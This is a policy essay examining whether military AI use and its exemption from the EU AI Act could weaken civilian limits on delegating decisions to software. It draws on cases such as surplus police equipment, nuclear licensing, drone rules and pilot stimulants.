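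Health care is a weaker example, because Palantir, a supplier with military roots, has reached millions of patients without bringing military levels of delegation. It first worked for England's National Health Service during the Covid-19 pandemic, under a contract for £1. In 2023 it and several partners won a contract worth up to £330 million for a system that helps hospitals manage waiting lists, operating theatres and discharges. A scheduling tool like this can affect who gets surgery first, but it does not diagnose patients.

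Other features moved from companies to the military. Palantir developed its Foundry software for commercial customers such as Airbus, which used it to find production problems. The US Army later built a system on Foundry to track equipment and personnel. Palantir's newer products also work on top of other companies' language models. The Information points out that Palantir does not develop its own.

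Palantir's latest commercial product, "sovereign AI", may have benefited more from military experience. It lets customers run and train models under their own control, so sensitive data does not have to go to an outside company. Intelligence agencies have demanded something similar for years. 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), an automated transcript, lists Tampa General Hospital as one of the customers.

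On the same call, Palantir forecast that the product would save McCarthy, a construction company, 30,000 hours a year, or about 15 full-time jobs, by turning project requirements into contract language for subcontractors. These contracts also determine who pays if something goes wrong, which would normally be a lawyer's concern. The forecast comes from the seller and doesn't show how carefully anyone will read the drafts. If McCarthy stops checking them, the time saved is more likely to be the reason than anything the Army has done.

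### Indra and Hensoldt

European defence companies also sell to both military and civilian customers. Spain's Indra makes military radars and civilian air-traffic control systems. Besliu reports that the company's IndraMind product is meant to automate critical defence operations and modernise civilian infrastructure. Indra also leads EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million European Defence Fund project that uses AI to help military networks respond to cyberattacks.

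The military practice of delegating decisions to software could easily suit civilians in cyber defence. A power company, unlike a loan officer, has to act faster than an attacker. If an intruder can spread through a network in minutes, waiting for an engineer to approve each response may be too slow. Software that isolates an infected military computer without human approval could do the same in a power station, but a false alarm there might also disconnect a machine needed to supply electricity.

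But commercial security products have been able to isolate infected computers automatically for years. EU-GUARDIAN might improve such tools or make power companies more willing to trust them, but it would not introduce the practice. Delegation could spread from military to civilian use through IndraMind, which has both markets, but that is not evidence that it has.

Dual-use equipment does not always reach civilian users. Hensoldt, a German sensor maker, has developed computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft. The company told Besliu that the systems have been used operationally, but that neither the computers nor the sensors have been used for civilian purposes. Besliu worries that knowledge and data from military projects could still move inside such companies without outsiders noticing. That is possible, but reusing a better way of combining sensor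 readings does not give the resulting system more authority to act.

### Surplus equipment for the police

Military equipment can also reach civilian agencies without a contractor or veteran bringing it. Since 1997 the Pentagon's 1033 programme has let American police forces take surplus military property, paying only for transport and upkeep. The equipment they have received originally cost more than $7 billion and ranges from armoured vehicles and rifles to office furniture and sleeping bags. Police must start using an item within a year of getting it, which gives them a reason to find a use for it.

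Two studies published together in 2017 suggested that the programme worked. *Police Officer on the Frontline or a Soldier?*, by Bove and Gavrilova, estimated that a 10% increase in military aid prevented about six crimes per 100,000 people. Forces with rising crime might ask for more equipment, which would make the equipment look useless or harmful. The study therefore used changes in national military spending, which affect how much surplus there is to give away but do not depend on crime in any one county. *Peacekeeping Force*, by Harris and colleagues, found fewer assaults on officers and fewer complaints from citizens, with no increase in deaths of suspects.

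A third study from that year, *Militarization and police violence* by Delehanty and colleagues, was less encouraging. It looked at four states and found that police in counties that received more equipment killed more people. They also killed more dogs, which the study counted because more violent crime might lead police to shoot more people but would not obviously lead them to shoot more dogs. But four states are a small sample, and the study could not rule out other differences between the counties as the cause.

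The main problem with the crime findings was the data. Early studies mostly added up equipment by county, though a county can contain many separate police forces, and the public records were poor at showing what each force still had. *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment to local police* (Gunderson et al., 2021) repeated the analysis with better records for individual forces and found no reduction in crime.

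Kenneth Lowande's *Police demilitarization and violent crime* (2021) used 3.8 million archived inventory records and found that most of the variation in how much equipment police held came from sources that earlier studies had not observed. In 2015 President Obama banned some items, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles, and several hundred police forces had to return theirs. Lowande compared these forces with others that kept similar equipment and found that giving it up had little or no detectable effect on violent crime or officers' safety.

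The later studies are more convincing because they use better data, and because looking at forced returns partly avoids the problem that police choose when to request equipment. Thousands of police forces accepted this equipment for two decades before researchers had reliable evidence on whether it reduced crime, and the first published answer was probably wrong. A benefits agency could likewise adopt military-tested AI because it seemed to work, before there was reliable evidence that it did.

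The 1033 programme transferred equipment that people still had to control, such as rifles and armoured trucks. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive attached to a bomb-disposal robot, a type of machine used by both bomb squads and soldiers. Killing with one was a new step for American police, but an officer still controlled it from a distance. Surplus drones that can follow a person by themselves would be different, because police would be delegating some of the task to the equipment.

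## How exempt military AI could weaken civilian rules

However military AI reaches a hospital, the hospital still has to obey civilian law. The last step of the claim is that this law fails to restrain hospitals. A gap might let them use a military system without proper checks, or politicians might loosen the rules because the armed forces manage without them. The European Union's AI Act is a good place to look for such a gap because it covers most civilian sectors and sets out where its military exemption ends.

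### Where the exemption ends

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this wording unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exemption depends on what a system is for, so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

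Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the part of the Act's preamble that explains how the Act applies to AI with both military and civilian uses. The table applies that passage to an army and a hospital.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who has to make the system comply? |
|---|---|---|
| An army uses a system built only for armies | No | Nobody |
| A hospital takes over that system, even temporarily | Yes | The hospital, unless the system already complies |
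| A supplier sells one system to both armies and hospitals | Yes, though the army's own use stays exempt | The supplier |
| An army uses a system built for hospitals | Not to the army's use | The supplier, for its sales to hospitals |

The Act applies even to temporary civilian use of military software. If an army lent a hospital its software for a week after an earthquake, the Act would cover that week. In practice, nobody could finish the required paperwork before the loan ended.

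The boundary is much less clear for national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) explains that the Act covers AI for "public security", which includes ordinary policing, but not AI for "national security". The EU's highest court distinguishes the two by how serious and immediate the threat is, and terrorism can fall under either. A government that called its border surveillance a matter of national security might keep it outside the Act. CFG reports that during the negotiations France, supported by Italy and Sweden, pushed for an exemption wide enough to cover AI surveillance in public places whenever a government invoked national security. Military software could then be used in civilian life without coming under the Act's civilian rules.

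The EU's Court of Justice might still narrow the exemption. In 2020 it ruled that national-security activities fall outside EU law only when governments carry them out without private companies. The AI Act's exemption also covers companies, which Vogiatzoglou thinks arguably conflicts with that ruling. She adds that EU data protection law still applies to many systems the AI Act exempts.

### An army triage tool in a hospital

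For example, an army might have a tool, trained on field hospital records, that ranks wounded soldiers by how urgently they need surgery. A civilian hospital might then get a copy and want to use it in its emergency department.

Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that most repurposed military systems would count as high-risk. Since nobody has sold this tool for civilian use, the hospital would probably have to meet the duties of a "provider", which normally fall on the company that develops or sells a system. It would have to:

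- identify the risks to patients and reduce them
- show that the data used for training and testing suit its patients
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years
- make the tool record its activity automatically
- test its accuracy and its security against attacks
- run a quality management system
- have the tool assessed, register it and give it the CE mark, which indicates that it meets EU rules

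As the tool's user, the hospital would also have to put trained staff in charge of overseeing it, monitor how it performs, and stop using it if it seemed dangerous.

These duties are demanding, but they still allow the hospital to delegate. The Act requires that staff can understand the tool's output, overrule it and switch the tool off, and that the design helps them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But it does not require a nurse to approve each ranking. A hospital could perhaps comply while copying the army's way of working, with the software ordering the queue and staff stepping in only when something looks wrong. The Act therefore limits delegation much less than a rule that a doctor must make every decision.

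Military logistics software that orders bandages would face even fewer obstacles, because it is not on the high-risk list. A hospital could probably let it place orders without anyone's approval. Much of the office work that armies are now automating is more like ordering supplies than triaging patients.

### What a regulator can no longer inspect

The technical documentation has to describe how the developers built the system, including their main design choices, what they designed it to optimise, where the data came from, and how they selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The Act did not require the army's supplier to record any of this. Some of the records may be secret, and the supplier may have deleted others.

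The hospital can make up for some of this by testing the tool on its own past patients. That should show whether a tool trained mostly on young men with blast injuries works for elderly women with chest pain. Rare problems are harder to find. Suppose the tool misses one in ten patients with an unusual heart condition. If only ten of the test patients have the condition, there is about a 35% chance that the tool misses none of them and appears safe. With 40 such patients, the chance falls below 2%. If the hospital had a list of the training data, it could see that the developers had hardly any such patients and would know to collect more test cases.

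When somebody changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the original provider to give them technical documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a defence supplier could put that condition in every contract. It is also unclear whether the duty applies to a company whose system was outside the Act when it was sold.

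Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi thinks that checking a military system when it enters the civilian market is too late. He told Besliu that regulators cannot then fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the model, or what they assumed. He also worries that military systems treat people as potential threats. This matters more for surveillance cameras than for triage tools, which armies build to save their own soldiers. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that military systems keep changing, so a single check would not be enough.

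Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes the idea that military AI is ungoverned. He says defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". His reply is reasonable, since an army has good reason to test a tool that decides which soldiers get surgery. The test records could also fill in much of the missing history. National law can impose similar duties. Constantino and van der Linden cite the Dutch intelligence service, whose governing law requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithms.

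Military certification shows only that a system suits the army. A triage tool could pass because it is accurate for 25-year-old soldiers and still be poor at judging 80-year-olds. Rules also need people to enforce them. The Pentagon chose an office in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Besliu describes Europe as having less central oversight than the Pentagon, though European armies may still do better. No EU institution has the authority to track AI systems funded by the European Defence Fund once the projects end.

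### The postponed rules

A hospital that adopted the army's triage tool in December 2026 would not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The rules for listed uses such as triage were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendments, which took effect on 27 July according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), moved the start to 2 December 2027. They also moved the date for AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act has separate transitional rules for systems already in use when the requirements begin.

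In the meantime, data protection law would still restrict the hospital's use of fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and the triage tool might need approval as a medical device. But the AI Act's requirement to assess such a tool now takes effect 16 months later than planned.

The postponement weakened a civilian limit on AI, but the military does not seem to have caused it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the changes, attributes them to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which made compliance more of a burden than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

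Official explanations can leave out political motives, and CFG describes a general push in Brussels for less regulation, but that push is about what rules cost businesses. Civilian limits on AI can weaken for reasons unrelated to the military, so a weaker limit is not by itself evidence that exempt military AI weakened it.

### Arguing from military success

Military use could also weaken civilian limits through politics. If an army's tool had ranked 10,000 casualties without a scandal, a health minister could cite that record to argue for dropping a rule that nurses must approve every triage ranking. This would persuade many people, though the record would be poor evidence. Secrecy might have hidden the mistakes, soldiers are not typical patients, and nobody would know how well army medics would have done without the tool.

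The closest real case is the transfer of surplus military equipment to the police. In 2017 the Trump administration lifted President Obama's ban on transferring some types of equipment, and Attorney General Jeff Sessions said studies had shown that the equipment reduced crime.

The case shows that officials can remove a civilian limit because of early evidence that turns out to be wrong. It is only partly comparable to military AI weakening civilian rules, because Sessions cited results from police forces, not the army, and the equipment did not make decisions. A fully comparable case would be an official citing Maven's record to oppose a human-review rule for benefits claims.

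### Asking for a defence company's freedom

Companies that have to keep people in charge might also demand the freedom defence companies have, though most would have little basis for doing so. A bank, for example, does not compete with an army, so it loses no customers when the army automates its paperwork.

Complaints about a military exemption make more sense in markets with both military and civilian buyers. A company that makes inspection drones might have to keep a pilot watching each flight, while a competitor tests pilotless software on military contracts. When the competitor enters the civilian market, it has thousands of hours of flight data that the first company was not allowed to collect. The first company could reasonably complain that the exemption gave its rival a head start, and it might ask regulators to let it test without a pilot too.

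The best-known recent lobbying against the AI Act did not use this argument. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the EU to postpone important parts of the Act for two years. They complained about complicated, overlapping rules and global competition. Airbus has a large defence business, so it knew how the military and civilian rules differed. Foreign competitors are an easier comparison for most companies, because politicians already worry about losing business to the United States and China.

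### Treating a slowdown as a security loss

There is better evidence that defence officials treat limits on AI as a danger to national security. Graham reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The remark likens AI development in general to a weapons programme, and a country that slows down its AI companies to one that gives up arms while its enemies keep theirs.

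The Pentagon took a similar position before most of its staff had access to these tools. In spring 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That May, John Sherman, then the department's chief information officer, mentioned people who had "advocated for taking a knee for six months" and answered "No", according to *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023).

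The argument has some force against a pause in AI development. A pause that stopped the Pentagon's commercial suppliers but not their Chinese rivals could leave the department with worse software. The argument has much less force against limits on delegating decisions to AI. A rule that a loan officer must sign every refusal does not stop anyone from training a better model, and an army could use that model however it liked.

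Politicians may not keep military and civilian AI rules apart. An AI company could argue that every restriction on its customers reduces its income, which slows its research and weakens the army. Each step is plausible, but the final effect could be tiny. If a human-review rule for loans cut an AI company's revenue by 0.5%, the effect on national defence would be hard to detect. Calling such a rule "disarmament" makes it easy to overlook how small its effect might be.

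Both remarks also came from officials defending their own department's supply of technology, and neither official was arguing about hospitals or banks. The remarks are evidence that senior people make this argument in public, but they do not by themselves show that any legislature dropped a civilian limit in response. The record contains no comparable evidence of a bank demanding the same freedom as an army.

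### Civilian rules can limit the military

Civilian rules can also affect the armed forces. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, warns defence officials that their exemptions protect them less than they assume. Armies buy many of the same products as civilians, so rules for civilian products affect what armies can buy. Court rulings on civilian AI could also affect military work outside combat, for example by settling who is liable when software goes wrong.

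Suppose hospitals may buy a triage tool only if it records every ranking and lets staff overrule it. Vogiatzoglou thinks making separate AI systems only for national security may not be profitable, so a supplier might well sell the army the hospital version. Army medics would then get a record of each ranking and a way to overrule it, even though no law required either.

Civilian rules carry over to military users of the same software more readily when they require features than when they govern how people use them. The army may get the override button, but it does not have to train anyone to use it. A law requiring a doctor to make the final decision does not carry over, because it applies to the doctor rather than the software.

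Cheverton welcomes some civilian influence, recommending that the military align its technical standards with civilian ones and adopt civilian tools for assessing risk and safety. This could matter most where both sides share a space, as military and civilian aircraft do. But much of the paper treats civilian rules as a threat to military supply. For example, restrictions on AI in policing might make similar military tools more expensive, because suppliers would have fewer customers to share the cost. PrimerAI, an AI company with defence customers, sponsored the paper, though the Atlantic Council says the author alone is responsible for its analysis.

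Cheverton therefore urges defence officials and companies to take part in debates on civilian AI rules. Their participation could improve the rules, since armies know a lot about testing equipment that can kill people. But the more civilian rules affect the products that armies buy, the more reason the exempt sector has to oppose or weaken them. A general would have no reason to care about a hospital rule, for example, if it didn't affect the army's software.

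### Safeguards when a system changes hands

Ajanovic would prefer safeguards on military AI itself, including bans on some uses, which would deal with problems before any system reached civilians. CFG thinks the EU is unlikely to extend the Act to defence or national security in the present political climate, so a more realistic option is to strengthen the checks that apply when a system moves into civilian use.

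The most obvious check is a full assessment before the first civilian use. The Act will require one for high-risk systems, and the EU could extend the requirement to systems like the logistics planner if they act without approval. An assessment should reveal that a triage tool fails elderly patients. But it cannot recover lost training records, and the requirement would not cover a system that a government had classified as a national-security tool. Constantino and van der Linden also ask what guarantees that anyone will comply. A regulator cannot fine a hospital for skipping the assessment if the regulator does not know the hospital has the tool.

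Better records would help with the missing history. A defence ministry could require suppliers to write the technical documentation during development and store a sealed copy. If a hospital later wanted the system, an inspector with a security clearance could read the file and tell the regulator about any problems without revealing secrets. The European Defence Fund could make this a condition of its grants. However, suppliers would have to document many systems that never reach civilians, and hospitals would have to trust an inspector's summary of data they could not see. The records would also be of limited use if the supplier retrained the model after writing them.

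A public register of military AI systems transferred to civilian use would help regulators decide which systems to check. Gambula points out that the EU cannot copy the Pentagon's central oversight, because its member states keep control of their own defence. Each country would have to report its own transfers, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest incentive not to. A contractor could also rebuild a military product from scratch for civilians, possibly with the same approval screens and default settings. The register would miss the new product because no system had been transferred.

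Regulators could address delegation more directly by requiring every transferred system to start in an advisory role, whatever freedom it had in the army. A hospital would have to present evidence from its own patients before letting the system act without approval. This would keep the hospital from adopting the army's default settings by accident, but nurses could still approve the system's rankings without reading them.

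Activity logs could reveal that problem if they recorded how long staff spent on each case and how often they overruled the software. The Act requires users to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short to show a slow change. If nurses spent a minute on each ranking in the first year and five seconds in the fourth, an inspector with six months of logs would see the five seconds but not the decline. Monthly averages would contain no patient data, and keeping them for ten years would cost almost nothing.

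All of these safeguards apply only to transferred systems. A hospital manager who used to run an army medical unit could buy an ordinary commercial model and set it up to work the way the army's did. The model would never have been exempt, so no transfer check would apply.

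## Civilian limits that held despite military use

Schmid notes that research on military spin-off has, with few exceptions, relied on case studies. Histories of the subject mostly follow technologies that reached civilians, so they offer little evidence about what stopped civilians from copying other military practices.

Schmid mentions stealth and the light-water nuclear reactor as military technologies that led to few later inventions. Stealth is a poor test of civilian limits because airlines have no reason to hide their planes from radar. The useful cases are those where armed forces used something heavily and some civilians wanted it too, but rules or costs limited civilian use. Nuclear reactors, drones and stimulant drugs for pilots all fit. Choosing cases where a limit held biases the sample toward limits that survived, so these cases can show how limits survive but not how often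 they do.

### Nuclear power stations

The Navy's submarine reactor soon led to a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. In 1962 the United States had seven prototype commercial plants, which used different materials to cool the reactor and control the reaction. By the mid-1960s the experiments were over, and water-cooled designs from Westinghouse and General Electric were standard. Electricity companies assumed, Ruttan writes, that a reactor "was just another way to boil water", and they did little research of their own.

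The expansion was already ending before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Electricity companies had placed their last reactor orders for decades in 1978. By then, construction costs had soared, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the companies had expected, and they were cancelling reactors they had ordered, eventually more than 100. The accident and the opposition it strengthened made a recovery much harder. A navy will pay a great deal for a reactor because it lets a submarine stay underwater for months, but an electricity company can burn coal or gas instead.

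Liability might have stopped the industry even earlier, but Congress removed that obstacle by law in 1957, before most of the plants existed. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per plant, so the law added $500 million of government cover and capped what the industry could owe.

Regulation also became more independent. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear technology, both military and civilian. In 1975 a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian licensing. Regulation is at most part of the reason for the lack of new reactors, which President Trump blamed on "overregulated complacency" in one of his nuclear orders of May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got their licence in 2012 but started up only in 2023 and 2024, at a total cost of more than $30 billion, over twice the original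 estimate.

France built dozens of reactors based on the Westinghouse design and was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power by the 1990s, so nothing in the Navy's design ruled out wide civilian use. In the United States, costs and politics stopped new construction, but existing plants still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity.

### Nuclear merchant ships

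Navies have built hundreds of nuclear-powered vessels, more than 200 of them for the United States. Only four cargo ships have been nuclear-powered: the American *Savannah*, the German *Otto Hahn*, the Japanese *Mutsu* and the Soviet *Sevmorput*. Russia also runs nuclear icebreakers, but these are state-owned and work in Arctic waters where refuelling is difficult.

The *Savannah* entered service in 1962. It cost about $47 million to build, more than half of it for the reactor and fuel. Running it cost about $2 million a year more than running an ordinary cargo ship, and the government retired it in the early 1970s. The *Mutsu* leaked radiation on its first test voyage in 1974, and protesting fishermen kept it out of its home port for more than six weeks. The ship never carried commercial cargo.

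Port access was a problem for every nuclear cargo ship. A nuclear warship visits foreign ports under agreements between governments, and its own government takes responsibility for any accident. A cargo ship needs insurance and access to many more ports. Governments negotiated a liability treaty for nuclear ships in 1962, but it never came into force, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union objected to it covering warships. The armed forces' wish to remain exempt therefore helped to limit civilian nuclear shipping.

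### Military tests as evidence for a civilian licence

The United States is now loosening its limits on nuclear power, officially drawing on military experience to do so. The NRC licenses commercial reactors, while the Energy Department and the Pentagon can authorise their own defence and demonstration reactors, as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026) explains. Another of Trump's May 2025 orders required the NRC to create a fast route for designs that either department had tested and found safe. The NRC is to review only the risks that come with a design's new use, not those the department has already addressed.

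In April 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a rule that would give developers of new types of reactor a third way to show that their safety features work, in addition to the existing two. They could cite a department's authorisation and a successful test. The NRC (2026) expects to avoid duplicate technical reviews as a result, but could not estimate how much money this would save.

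According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's October announcement, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026), applicants who use this data must still meet all NRC requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Suppose the Army runs a small reactor on a remote base, and its manufacturer wants to sell the same model to a town near an earthquake fault. The manufacturer could submit the Army's test results to show that the cooling system works, but it would still have to address the earthquake risk.

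The standard for a licence therefore stays the same, but the evidence can come from the military. A good argument for this is that results from a working reactor can be more convincing than a computer simulation. But a mistake in the first review could go uncaught if the second reviewer skips that part. An army may also accept risks on a guarded base that it would not accept beside a school. The campaign groups Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026) told the NRC that its proposal conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act and other laws.

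The law firm Perkins Coie, in *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026), also notes that the Army and Air Force want to buy very small reactors. This gives manufacturers a profitable first market, and data from those sales can then speed up a civilian licence. Military buyers would therefore pay for some of the evidence used in civilian licensing as well as for the early reactors.

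The rule was due to take effect in late November 2026, so it has hardly any record yet. Some of the loosening also has nothing to do with the military. In March, the NRC finished a separate licensing route suited to reactors that aren't cooled by water, almost two years before a 2019 law required it to. But the October rule is the clearest example so far of how military use could weaken a civilian limit on AI. A health regulator could similarly let an army's tests of a triage tool count toward approval for hospitals.

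### Drones in civilian airspace

American military drones flew more than 3,400 missions over South-East Asia between 1964 and 1975, and Predator drones were flying surveillance over Bosnia by 1995. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not grant the first exemptions for commercial drones under its modern rules until 2014, and its general rule for small drones followed in 2016.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still requires operators to keep their drones in sight unless they get an individual waiver, as the think tank CSIS explains in *Beyond Line of Sight*. Drones must also give way to all other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved just over 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The FAA had forecast a commercial fleet of more than a million drones by then.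 One waiver can cover many drones, so the share that may fly out of sight is unknown.

The limit exists mainly because other people use the sky. Helicopters, gliders and crop dusters often fly below 500 feet, where small drones also fly. Over a battlefield, a drone usually flies in airspace the military controls. In the United States, the armed forces are exempt from many civilian rules, but they generally still need the FAA's permission to fly drones outside airspace reserved for them. The safety record of military drones was not reassuring either. In 2014 the *Washington Post* counted more than 400 major crashes of large American military drones since 2001.

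Another military exemption makes it harder to automate civilian drones. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, and most drone operators with waivers rely on this signal to avoid collisions. But a 2018 law stops the FAA from requiring the broadcast equipment on some military aircraft, including fighters and bombers. The FAA can also let other aircraft on sensitive missions switch it off. A drone then needs a camera, microphone or radar to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, which may add cost and weight.

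The limit has loosened mostly through civilian experience. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) credits a "crawl-walk-run approach", in which small early operations produced data for later rules. The report's history starts in 2014 and does not mention military flying. The agency has also begun using AI to process waivers faster and with less labour. If that works well, exceptions could become much more common without a change in the law.

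In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing many of the waivers with a general rule. It would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including cargo, to fly up to 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). Software would do most of the flying, which would be a substantial step in delegation. Company staff would supervise the flights, and none of them would need a pilot's licence.

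The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, with exceptions such as near airports and over the most densely populated areas. Private pilots have understandably objected strongly, since it is hard to give way to a small drone you can't see. The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026. The trade site DroneXL (2026) blames the dispute for the agency missing a deadline of 1 February, which President Trump had set in his order "Unleashing American Drone Dominance".

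Congress set a later deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule, which had been under White House review since July and was still there on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA still approves flights one at a time. In November it authorised a Skyways drone to fly from a Shell site in Louisiana to an oil platform in the Gulf (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*).

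The military may still have helped indirectly. Trump's order covers military drones as well as civilian flights, and it treats the industry as a matter of national strength. That is political pressure on security grounds, which is different from using the military's flying record to show that civilian flights are safe.

### Stimulants for pilots

Aircrews on both sides took amphetamines during the Second World War. The US Air Force has allowed a related drug, dextroamphetamine, for much of the time since. Its chief of staff banned these "go pills" in 1992, but the Air Force brought them back within a few years. Military doctors issue them for long missions. In 2001 a B-2 bomber with two pilots flew for about 44 hours on a raid on Afghanistan.

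American civil pilots may not fly on these drugs. The FAA does not give a medical certificate to anyone taking them, and airlines must run random tests for amphetamines. Airlines manage tiredness by limiting pilots' working hours. Under rules in force since 2014, two pilots on a passenger flight may fly for no more than eight or nine hours, depending on when they start, and must get ten hours of rest beforehand. For longer flights, airlines add pilots and give them somewhere to sleep.

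An airliner has room for a relief crew, unlike a two-seat bomber, and this alternative probably did as much as the regulator to keep the limit in place. The military's need never became general, much like the need for the curved-board program in Urban and von Hippel's study.

Accidents gave regulators another reason for caution. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar and killed four. Defence lawyers partly blamed go pills, though the Air Force did not accept this explanation. An airline regulator would have little to gain from allowing a drug that lawyers could blame for a crash.

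The limit has hardly loosened. In 2023 the FAA made it easier for people with an old diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which doctors often treat with stimulants, to get a certificate, but applicants on the quicker route must have been off the medication for at least four years. Military experience does not appear to have influenced the change.

Stimulants did spread where nobody checked who was using them. Japan's armed forces gave methamphetamine to their personnel during the Second World War. Afterwards, military stocks reached the civilian market, where drug companies were also selling it openly. In 1948, a Japanese office worker could buy the pills without the medical examinations and random tests that airline pilots now face. Use grew until the government banned the drug in 1951.

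### What the limits depended on

| Case | What mainly held the limit | Has it loosened? | Did military experience help to loosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power | Cost, licensing, public opposition | Yes, with new licensing routes in 2026 | Yes, military tests can now support a licence |
| Nuclear merchant ships | Cost, port access, liability | Hardly | No, a dispute over warships helped block a liability treaty |
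| Drones beyond the operator's sight | The aviation regulator, danger to other aircraft | Yes, by waiver, with a general rule pending | Not visibly, though security politics added pressure |
| Stimulants for civil pilots | The aviation regulator, a practical alternative | Hardly | No |

In all four cases, somebody outside the organisation that wanted the technology could refuse permission. The outsiders who might get hurt, such as pilots or fishermen, also knew about the danger and could object. Cost was decisive for the ships and very important for the power stations, but it did little to limit small drones, which are cheap. Cost is not a reliable limit on AI either, because many AI tools are cheap or free.

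### Where AI has the same supports

Aviation has the most such limits. Regulators approve both aircraft and pilots, and investigators publish the causes of crashes. US airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight. In October 2022, the US Air Force tried flying its KC-46 tanker, which is based on the Boeing 767 airliner, with one pilot at the controls. Aircraft makers had also been asking European regulators to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody had adequately shown this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The civilian limit held, though this was a mild test because the military had run only a few trials.

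Diagnosis and treatment are well protected in medicine. Doctors need licences, many diagnostic programs need approval as medical devices, and patients can sue. But medical failures are harder to see than a plane crash. If software ranks a patient's case as less urgent than it is and the doctor finds the cancer six months late, the delay may look like bad luck. Licensing also covers the doctor's decision much better than the paperwork behind it. A doctor who reads only an AI summary of a patient's history can still sign the diagnosis, even if the summary left out an important symptom.

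In finance, many of the supports protect fair treatment but not human decision-making. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and applicants can sue over discrimination. Neither rule requires a person to make the decision, and banks were scoring applications automatically long before language models existed. Banks also miss some of their mistakes, because they eventually learn which loans go bad but not which applicants rejected by the software would have repaid.

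Recipients of public benefits have weak protection against automated decisions, given how much they can lose. In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. But the right to a hearing helps only people who understand the notice and respond in time, and it does not stop an agency from automating the first decision. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse unemployment claimants of fraud, often without any human review. The state later checked about 22,000 of the automatic findings and found that 93% were wrong.

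Courts, journalists and claimants' lawyers exposed the errors and helped bring back human review in Michigan, but the process was slow, and thousands of people had already lost money. A benefits agency also has a conflict of interest similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's before 1975, because the government that writes the rules saves money when payments stop. The EU's AI Act lists both benefits and credit scoring as high-risk, but the requirements for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

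Ordinary office work has almost none of these supports. Suppose a furniture company lets an AI agent choose its suppliers, answer their emails and approve invoices under $5,000. Nobody at the company needs a licence for this, and no inspector checks how often a person reads the invoices. If the agent overpays by 2%, the loss may go unnoticed in the year's accounts. Suppliers it rejects may never learn that software made the decision.

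Because the company bears the losses from its own mistakes, its managers have some reason to avoid automation that works badly. Those losses don't restrain automation that works well, which is the kind that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Delegation can therefore spread most easily in office work, but military use also has the least influence there. The furniture company faces no rule that an army's example could weaken, and it can buy the same agent whether or not the Pentagon uses it. Military influence matters more if it prevents new limits, for example if officials cite the Pentagon's experience to argue against a proposed duty to report serious errors by AI agents. Such a duty would make it easier to detect failures that might otherwise go unnoticed, as accident reports do in aviation.
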